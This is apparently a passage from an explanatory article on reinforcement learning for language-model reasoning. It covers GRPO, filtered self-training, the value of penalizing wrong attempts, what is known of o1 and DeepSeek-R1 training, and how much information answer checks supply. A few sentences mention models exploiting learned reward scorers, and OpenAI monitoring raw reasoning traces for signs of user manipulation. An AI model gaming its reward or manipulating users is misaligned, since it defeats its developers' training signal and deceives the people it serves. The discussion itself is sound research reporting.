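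Incorrect attempts can still be useful in practice, despite the proof. OREAL also trains on them, reshaping their rewards to keep their gradients consistent with those of the correct attempts. It also uses a learned model to identify the important tokens in long traces. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, but this score reflects all the components together.

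### Baselines and GRPO

The average in REINFORCE is right, but individual samples vary widely around it. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this high variance as a well-known limitation of the method. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward. The unfiltered gradient averages to zero, so any $b$ that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged:

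$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) - b \cdot 0$$

Without a baseline, trace A in the ticket example pushes the score up by 0.7 and trace B contributes nothing. Subtracting a baseline of 0.3, the average reward, reduces trace A's push to $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Trace B's reward becomes −0.3, which turns its unweighted downward push of 0.3 into an upward push of $(-0.3) \times (-0.3) = 0.09$. The average push is still 0.21, but the variance falls by about two thirds. Incorrect attempts now contribute by moving the model away from what it wrote.

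Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

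Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage as its weight. For a group of eight attempts, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive weight, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the group has no effect. GRPO also borrows clipping from PPO. When a run takes several steps on one batch, clipping limits how far that batch can change a token's probability.

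The argument about strategies also holds for GRPO. A trace that uses the worse strategy still gets a positive advantage if it happens to reach the correct answer, but with success rates of 90% and 20%, the better strategy's average advantage is about +0.70 and the worse one's is about −0.70 in large groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely as long as it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

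### How each method weights easy and hard problems

All these methods raise the probability $p$ of answering a problem correctly, but they differ in how much weight they give each problem. Davis and Recht show that counting every accepted trace equally maximizes average accuracy. This objective therefore requires the imbalance in a pooled training set, where an easy problem supplies nine times as many traces as a hard one. Averaging the accepted traces within each problem before combining problems comes close to maximizing the logarithm of accuracy. GRPO comes close to maximizing $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

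The table shows how much weight each method puts on improving a problem's accuracy, at three levels of current accuracy and with many attempts per problem.

| Method | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every accepted trace equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average accepted traces per problem | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

With only eight attempts, the 20 in the table drops to 6.7, because most groups at 5% accuracy contain no correct trace to average.

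Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives over plain accuracy, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, whose gradient combines the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its method, MaxRL, sums the gradients of the correct attempts and divides by the number of correct attempts rather than the total number of attempts. On four mathematics benchmarks, two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat those trained with GRPO when each model had a single attempt per problem. They also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples when a perfect checker picked out the correct answers. Real training stops well short of the shared optimum, so the weighting does seem to matter.

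### When almost every attempt is correct

The filter has less effect as accuracy rises. Since the unfiltered gradient averages to zero, the correct and incorrect parts must cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The expected signal in the accepted traces therefore comes entirely from leaving out the rejected ones. If the model writes trace A with probability 0.99, a hundred attempts contain about 99 copies of A, which raise the score by 0.01 each, and one copy of B, which would lower it by 0.99. These changes would cancel, so the score rises only because the filter discards B.

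At 99% accuracy, the accepted traces have a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the model's ordinary output, compared with 1.2 at 30% accuracy. Training only on correct attempts is then close to pure self-distillation, which trains on the model's own outputs without checking whether they are correct. The expected gain is also tiny. If the model used two strategies equally often, and they succeeded 99.5% and 98.5% of the time, the gain would be 0.0025 percentage points.

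The accepted traces still change the weights, however. With almost nothing to filter out, most of the update comes from sampling noise in a finite batch. GRPO avoids much of this noise because groups in which every attempt succeeds have no effect.

### What incorrect attempts add

Because of the cancellation, raising the probability of correct attempts has the same expected gradient as lowering the probability of incorrect ones, so any difference between the two must come from finite batches and repeated steps.

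Suppose the model can open its solution to the ticket problem in three ways. It starts with the adults' fares 30% of the time, treats the three children as 1.5 adults 10% of the time, and charges all five visitors the adult fare 60% of the time. Only the first two openings lead to the right answer. The table shows how one sampled attempt changes the raw score of each opening.

| Sampled attempt | Adults' fares first | Children as 1.5 adults | Five full fares |
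|---|---|---|---|
| Reward adults' fares first | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Reward children as 1.5 adults | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Penalize five full fares | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Averaged over the model's own sampling, rewards alone change the scores by +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24, and penalties alone change them by the same amounts. But the rarer correct opening is missing from 43% of groups of eight attempts. In those groups, training only on correct attempts lowers its score, while penalizing the incorrect attempts raises it.

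In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight attempts per problem.

| Training | Pass@1 on MATH | Pass@256 on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
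| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct attempts at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training the model only by penalizing incorrect attempts raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and preserved its full pass@256. Training only on correct attempts made the outputs much less varied and lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Penalties stop when the model stops making mistakes, whereas rewards keep reinforcing answers it already gets right.

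Penalties raise the probability of every alternative, including other wrong ones, in proportion to its current probability, so they depend on the model already favouring good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving penalties more weight when the starting model is strong. Penalties can also destabilize training when the samples come from an older policy, because a run can keep lowering a rejected trace's log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that this can lead to catastrophic failure. Dropping the incorrect attempts puts an upper bound on the objective and makes training stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that GRPO performed about equally well with only positive updates, only negative updates or both.

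*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of handling incorrect attempts, using a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is filtered self-training that continues from the current model and samples four new attempts per problem in each iteration. RAFT++ adds clipping and corrects for the small difference between the current model and the one that generated the samples. Reinforce gives correct attempts a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1. Reinforce-Rej does the same but drops problems whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

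| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO without training on any incorrect attempts. It learned faster at first, but GRPO overtook it. RAFT++ slowed after about 100 iterations, once its outputs had become much less varied. Clipping settings that allowed larger increases in probability preserved more variety and improved RAFT++'s later results.

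To find out why GRPO beats Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues added its features to Reinforce one at a time on the Llama model. Dropping problems with no correct attempt helped most. Dropping problems with only correct attempts did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. This fits the zero-gradient result. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, Reinforce gives them all a reward of −1, so the updates average out to zero and add only noise. But this explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives these attempts a weight of zero, and that change alone did not improve results.

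### Iterated fine-tuning against online reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning differ mainly in how often they take new samples and what they do with incorrect ones. *B-STaR* (2024) describes one intermediate form between STaR, which restarts from the original model each round, and GRPO. This method, online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, carries over both the weights and the optimizer's state from round to round. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, under the usual modelling assumptions, GRPO reduces to filtered iterated fine-tuning. In its experiments on GSM8K and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, iterated fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect samples performed about as well as GRPO.

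Chaudhry found a much larger gap between GRPO and one round of filtered fine-tuning. The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of integers, such as keeping the multiples of 7 and tripling them, and report a single number. Each method used 19,200 attempts at the same 100 problems of mixed difficulty. Filtered fine-tuning sampled all its attempts from the starting model, while GRPO sampled 64 at a time from the model as updated so far. Filtered fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, and GRPO raised it to 78.8%, even though only filtered fine-tuning had its settings tuned for the task.

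Chaudhry had predicted that choosing better problems would close most of the gap between filtered fine-tuning and GRPO. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, so Chaudhry restricted both methods to the 73 problems that the starting model solved sometimes but not always. One round of filtered fine-tuning then reached 66.9%, three rounds with new samples reached 70.1%, and GRPO reached 77.8%. Resampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, though running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. This doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues' finding that problems with no correct attempt harmed Reinforce, because filtered fine-tuning never trains on those problems.

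The gap was mostly on hard problems. On the hardest third of the test set, the starting model scored 29.0%, the models with one round of filtered fine-tuning scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. Only 595 of the 7,961 accepted traces from the mixed set came from hard problems. Chaudhry did not cap the number of traces per problem, and suggests that a cap might have narrowed the gap.

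Under GRPO, problems also stopped contributing updates as the model mastered them. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical results rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, so the updates came from problems the model still sometimes got wrong. A training set collected at the start keeps the original model's balance of easy and hard problems.

The two methods give similar results when filtered fine-tuning keeps sampling from the current model and trains on many different problems, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Their results differ when a model trains repeatedly on old samples from a few problems, or when correct attempts at hard problems are rare. They also differ late in training, when learning only from successes has made the outputs too uniform. Chaudhry did not test filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every step, so it is unclear how much of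 that gap came from old samples and how much from ignoring failures.

Some developers alternate between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on filtered traces. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four traces per question from the improved model and filtered them, partly by having another model judge the quality of the reasoning. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the roughly one million remaining traces, then started a second stage of reinforcement learning from that copy.

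## What is known about the training of o1 and later reasoning models

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, describes the training in only a few sentences. Four months later, DeepSeek explained step by step how it had trained R1, a model with scores similar to o1's. Most public knowledge about training reasoning models therefore comes from R1 and other open models, and much of what people write about o1 is inference.

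### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

According to OpenAI, a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught o1 to think productively in its chain of thought, and the process was highly data-efficient. Two plots from OpenAI show that o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rises smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the compute the model uses to think about each problem. Both plots show compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required multiplying the compute rather than adding fixed amounts.

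With one attempt per problem on the 2024 exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. OpenAI had therefore trained a model to judge o1's answers, but it didn't disclose in its announcement whether it also used such a model to train o1.

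Three of o1's developers gave a few more details in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Akkaya confirmed that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to think. Lightman recalled an early model that beat the team's specialized systems at mathematics. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach, which he had not expected from a model that only predicts one token after another. When an interviewer asked whether the method stays the same for problems whose answers are hard to verify, Lightman talked about releasing the model and seeing how people use it.

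The announcement doesn't disclose the algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training problems, the size of the model or the amount of compute. OpenAI published a few full traces but decided to show users only summaries written by the model. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the raw traces, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to look acceptable or to show users unedited ones.

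### Four hypotheses about o1

In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* (late 2024), Rush and Ritter collected clues about o1 from OpenAI's statements, published research, conversations with experts and rumours on social media. They took "reinforcement learning" to mean that the training signal came from problems with checkable answers, and "data-efficient" to mean that the set of problems was limited. They also assumed that o1 was a single model and had not learned by following expert examples. They quote OpenAI as saying that a model trained with reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought can do even better than one trained on chains written by people.

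Rush and Ritter considered four ways OpenAI might have used an answer check. The simplest was guess and check, their name for filtered self-training. It is easy to scale, and methods such as ReST-EM had already produced good results. But nobody had shown that it could teach a model to plan or to correct its own mistakes. It is also an inefficient form of search, because the model gets no feedback until it finishes a whole trace.

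Process rewards would give feedback sooner by scoring each step. One way to score a step is to let the model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Trace B for the ticket problem begins by charging all five visitors the full fare, 5 × 12 = 60. The model can still recover by subtracting the children's discount of 18, so perhaps four continuations out of ten end in 42. If it instead halves the total to 30, hardly any will. A second model can learn to predict these scores, so the extra continuations don't have to be generated each time. Published experiments had shown that such guidance helps, but it was less clear whether it would lead to planning, or how one model could both write and score the steps.

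Soon after o1's release, Lambert guessed in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the model wrote several candidates for each step and rated them itself. Part of the evidence was o1-preview's price of $60 per million output tokens, which seemed high for a model that was probably no larger than GPT-4o. But Lambert also noted that an OpenAI representative had described o1 as a model, not a system.

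Guided search explores many partial solutions during training, and the model then learns from the best paths, as in expert iteration. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a major success for reinforcement learning, used guided search for board games, and DeepMind's AlphaProof used a similar approach to find formal proofs in Lean. However, the algorithm is complicated, keeping many unfinished traces open takes a lot of compute, and comments from OpenAI suggested that the company did not use guided search.

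The fourth possibility was to train on composite traces that contain a mistake and its correction. For the ticket problem, a developer could take trace B up to its answer of 30, add a remark that only children get the discount, and continue with trace A. This would directly explain how o1 learned to correct itself, but there was little evidence that it worked. A model might learn to ignore the planted mistakes, or they might differ from the ones it makes itself. Lightman's surprise at the backtracking also counts against this possibility, since a team that had built corrections into the training data would have expected the model to backtrack.

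All these inferences depend partly on the wording of a product announcement, and Lambert called OpenAI's release material mostly marketing. The statement that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" might be a generous description of something earlier models did occasionally. The published traces, which show o1 trying an approach, expressing doubt about it and switching to another, are better evidence, although OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

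### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version of its paper that September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero and R1. Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO alone. It gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. Guo and colleagues' supplement lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and at least 17,000 coding problems. The mathematics problems exclude proofs because they are hard to check. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward for a correct answer between an eighth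 and a quarter of the time.

Each update to R1-Zero used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. DeepSeek generated the attempts 8,192 at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already been updated 15 times since generating the last batch when it trained on it.

R1-Zero finished training at 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts. Over roughly the first 8,200 updates, its responses grew steadily longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length. DeepSeek then doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Part of the improvement therefore came from allowing longer responses.

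R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. **A small starting dataset.** DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite more. People checked the results. Fine-tuning on this dataset produced a model called Dev1.
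2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** DeepSeek trained Dev1 with GRPO and answer checks. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The result was Dev2.
3. **Rejection sampling.** DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning traces remained. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the combined set to produce Dev3.
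4. **Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks.** The last stage ran for 1,700 updates and produced R1. Answer checks supplied the reward for reasoning tasks, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 updates, to keep the model from exploiting their flaws.

In the third stage, some problems had answers that a simple rule could not check, so DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses to these problems with reference answers. This check uses a language model, but the reference answers still come from outside the model being trained.

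The table shows the models' scores on AIME, on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to a reference model's.

| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Policy gradient | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on filtered, rewritten traces | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
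| Dev2 | Policy gradient | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on filtered traces and other data | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Policy gradient | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek filtered traces before each round of fine-tuning and used policy gradients to train R1-Zero, Dev2 and R1. Dev1 scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small starting dataset. Reinforcement learning then recovered 15 of those points.

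The larger filtered dataset raised the AIME score by another 4 points, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.9% to 95.4%. Dev3 improved most at editing code, where its score on the Aider benchmark rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute this gain to the added software-engineering and general data. They don't report a version of Dev3 trained on unfiltered traces, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

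### What R1 suggests about o1

In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. Rush concluded that the simplest of the four hypotheses had been right. "It's just Guess and Check," he wrote, in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On DeepSeek's r1*.

DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and guided search, without success. With process rewards, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the trained scorer. Guided search was difficult because there are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a chess position. Limiting the branches could leave the search stuck on poor solutions, and the model that guided the search was hard to train. Guo and colleagues caution that these failures don't prove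 that either approach is unworkable.

The main objection to guess and check was that nobody had seen it teach a model to correct itself. R1-Zero also weakens that objection, because it learned to re-examine its work and try other approaches without composite traces or a reward for reflection. During training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reflecting. Mowshowitz did not find this surprising, since the pretraining data would have contained all the usual problem-solving strategies.

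Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that some web pages in DeepSeek's pretraining data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, though DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. To rule out prior exposure to o1-style traces, DeepSeek ran the same kind of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its standard fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without o1's traces, though this model was far weaker than R1.

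A strong starting model seems to matter too. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Guess and check is therefore enough to reach roughly o1's level, but OpenAI could have reached it another way. "Guess and check" also describes R1 only loosely. Rush and Ritter's version trains on successful attempts and discards the rest, as DeepSeek did when selecting data for fine-tuning. R1's GRPO stages also use failed attempts, which they make less likely.

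### Published recipes since R1

R1 gave other developers a training method they could adapt. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" in the field. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups o1, R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as systems in which reinforcement learning for reasoning became central, partly because programs can check the results of many reasoning tasks.

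*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler training sequence than DeepSeek's. The developers first fine-tuned two versions of the model, one for following instructions and one for longer reasoning. They then trained each separately with a variant of GRPO, giving the reasoning version harder mathematics problems. A program could check the answer to every prompt, so they didn't need a learned reward model, whose errors might have obscured the training signal.

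*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) applies the same ideas to an agent that writes and runs code to answer questions about the weather. It compares filtered fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and the first followed by the second. A trace passes the filter only if the final answer is correct and the agent called the tool that the question requires, which rules out some lucky guesses. A trace can still pass if the agent made an error in its code and then fixed it, so the training data can include examples of self-correction. The developers keep at most two traces per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses.

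The amount of training data that passes the filter also depends on the starting model. In about 5,700 attempts each, a model with 4 billion parameters produced 1,801 traces that earned full credit and used the required tool, while one with 27 billion produced 3,125. The weaker model therefore had fewer successful traces to train on, even though it had more to learn.

Large companies have also continued to publish reports. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites one from Microsoft on MAI-Thinking-1, subtitled "Building a Hill-Climbing Machine", and one from Xiaomi on MiMo-V2.6, subtitled "Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement". Both subtitles describe training as repeated improvement, much as OpenAI did when it reported that o1 kept getting better with more reinforcement learning.

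Even open developers often don't release their training problems or the checks used to grade answers. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz complained that the original R1 paper contained almost nothing about the environments used for reinforcement learning. A later supplement gives the number and type of problems, and DeepSeek has released the model's weights and samples of its data, but the samples are not enough to repeat the training exactly. For o1, outsiders don't know even the basic mix of tasks, or how much of the reward came from answer checks and how much from models trained as judges.

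### Training new models on old models' traces

A trained reasoning model can supply data for its successor. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in two. Collecting ten correct traces takes about 1,000 attempts with the pretrained model but about 20 after reinforcement learning. A developer can fine-tune a new model on those traces so that it starts reinforcement learning with a higher success rate.

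DeepSeek documents several uses of training on a model's correct reasoning. R1-Zero generated the traces behind R1's starting dataset, and Dev2 generated the 600,000 traces used to train Dev3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the full set of about 800,000 examples, which included those 600,000 traces, without any reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. For a smaller model, training on a stronger model's successful traces took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning.

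Whether OpenAI used o1 in this way is conjecture. Willison (2025) quoted a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next one. Gwern suggested that every problem o1 solved could become a training example for its successor, o3. OpenAI could cut the dead ends from a long trace so that the new model would learn to reach the answer more directly. Gwern was outside OpenAI and did not have access to its training data.

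Gwern suggests reducing traces to the shortest path, but DeepSeek's documented practice when it built R1's starting dataset was to prefer traces that included reflection and verification. Removing every dead end could give a successor model fewer examples of how to recover from a mistake. With either approach, a developer needs a way to confirm the answers, and a stronger model doesn't remove that need when the problems get harder.

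## How much information the answer check supplies

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out learning from self-generated text. It concerns mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the average number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If some process produces $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ can't contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

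$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$$

A photocopy of a blurred photograph, for example, can't show more of the scene than the photograph does.

### The objection and the outside source

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to self-training. Let $C$ be the correct answers to a set of problems and $M_t$ the model after $t$ rounds. If the model writes all its own training text and nothing else enters the loop, the next model depends on $C$ only through the current one, so

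$$I(C;M_{t+1}) \leq I(C;M_t)$$

At best, a round preserves what the model knows about the answers. In practice, the model loses some of it through finite samples and training errors, which is how Li and colleagues explain model collapse. Random sampling doesn't help by itself, because random numbers contain no information about what museum tickets cost.

An answer check changes the bound because its verdicts, $V$, come from outside the model:

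$$I(C;M_{t+1}) \leq I(C;M_t) + I(C;V \mid M_t)$$

The last term is the information the verdicts add about the correct answers, beyond what is in the current model. The theorem still holds, but it now limits the next model to the information in the current model and the verdicts combined. Sampling produces different candidates, and the verdicts determine which ones to reinforce.

The source of the verdicts has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier judgements, with no outside standard. It became stricter each round, although the responses stayed the same, and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

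### Storing the results of computation

A second reply to the objection does not depend on outside information. The data processing inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, and real models have limited computation. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), Gwern writes that the theorem "means much less than meets the eye". The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so games played by the engine Stockfish contain no information that the rules lack. A language model trained on those games can still learn to play well without searching, because training stores results of the engine's search in the model's weights. Similarly, if a reasoning model tries many approaches before one works, training on that trace can reduce how much the next model has to search.

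*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encryption as an example. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover a text from its encrypted version, so both versions contain the same information about, say, the topic. A reader with limited computation can guess the topic only from the plain text. Decryption therefore increases the information that reader can use, though it adds none in the theorem's sense.

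What a model can learn from computed data depends on the kind of computation as well as the amount. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how a row of black and white cells would look after 48 applications of a fixed rule. One rule gave a simple pattern that the model learned quickly. Another gave results so close to random that the model made no progress. With a third, the model kept improving slowly as it found more structure. All three rules take the same amount of computation to run.

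In mathematics, the two replies overlap. The answer to the ticket problem follows from the question, so a perfect reasoner would already be certain of 42 and learn nothing from an answer key. A model that is uncertain between 42 and 30 does learn from the key, because whoever wrote it has already done the calculation. The number of bits in a verdict therefore depends on how uncertain the model is.

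### Bits per attempt and per accepted trace

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the verdict on one attempt carries at most $H(p)$ bits on average:

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This comes to 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An almost certain failure supplies very little information. The formula gives a maximum because the model may be able to predict some verdicts. If it can reread trace B and detect that the adults shouldn't get a discount, the check's rejection adds less information.

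Another way to count the bits is per accepted trace. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it happens, so each accepted trace carries 6.6 bits when the success rate is 1%. This is also the KL divergence, in bits, of the accepted traces from the model's ordinary output. But at that rate the model needs 100 attempts on average to produce one accepted trace.

The two counts agree once the failures are included. A hundred attempts supply an average of 0.081 bits each, or 8.1 bits in total. The one success supplies about 6.6 bits, and the 99 failures supply about 0.0145 bits each, or about 1.4 bits together.

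| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per success | Bits from the success | Bits from the failures | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 6.64 | 1.44 | 8.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 3.32 | 1.37 | 4.69 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Filtered self-training uses the successes and discards the failures. On hard problems, this keeps most of the information from the answer check, but at a success rate of 90%, it discards about 70% of that information.

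Gwern applies the same arithmetic to human selection. Picking one sample out of 1,024 adds at most 10 bits, since $\log_2 1024 = 10$.

### The total for a training run

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information the answer check supplies over a whole training run. The run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Each verdict supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

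The estimate helped explain a result about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added parameters, called an adapter. The smallest standard adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million, more than enough to store 320,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, adapters of this size performed as well as training all the weights, but in supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind once the dataset outgrew their capacity.

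When every problem has a single correct answer, the verdicts supply even less outside information. Once an attempt at the ticket problem passes, the trainer knows the answer is 42 and could mark all later attempts without the key. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, the key can add only 3.3 bits for that problem, however many attempts the model makes. For 10,000 such problems, that is 33,000 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. Later attempts can still improve the model, because comparing them with 42 sorts new traces into successes and failures, and training stores the results of that computation in the model.

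### Ord's comparison with pretraining

These totals are tiny compared with those in pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining does.

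In pretraining, each token can supply at most about 16 bits of information, the amount needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Most tokens soon become fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that they supply about 3 bits each for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single verdict, which supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long software tasks, an attempt might take a million tokens, reducing this to less than a millionth of a bit per token.

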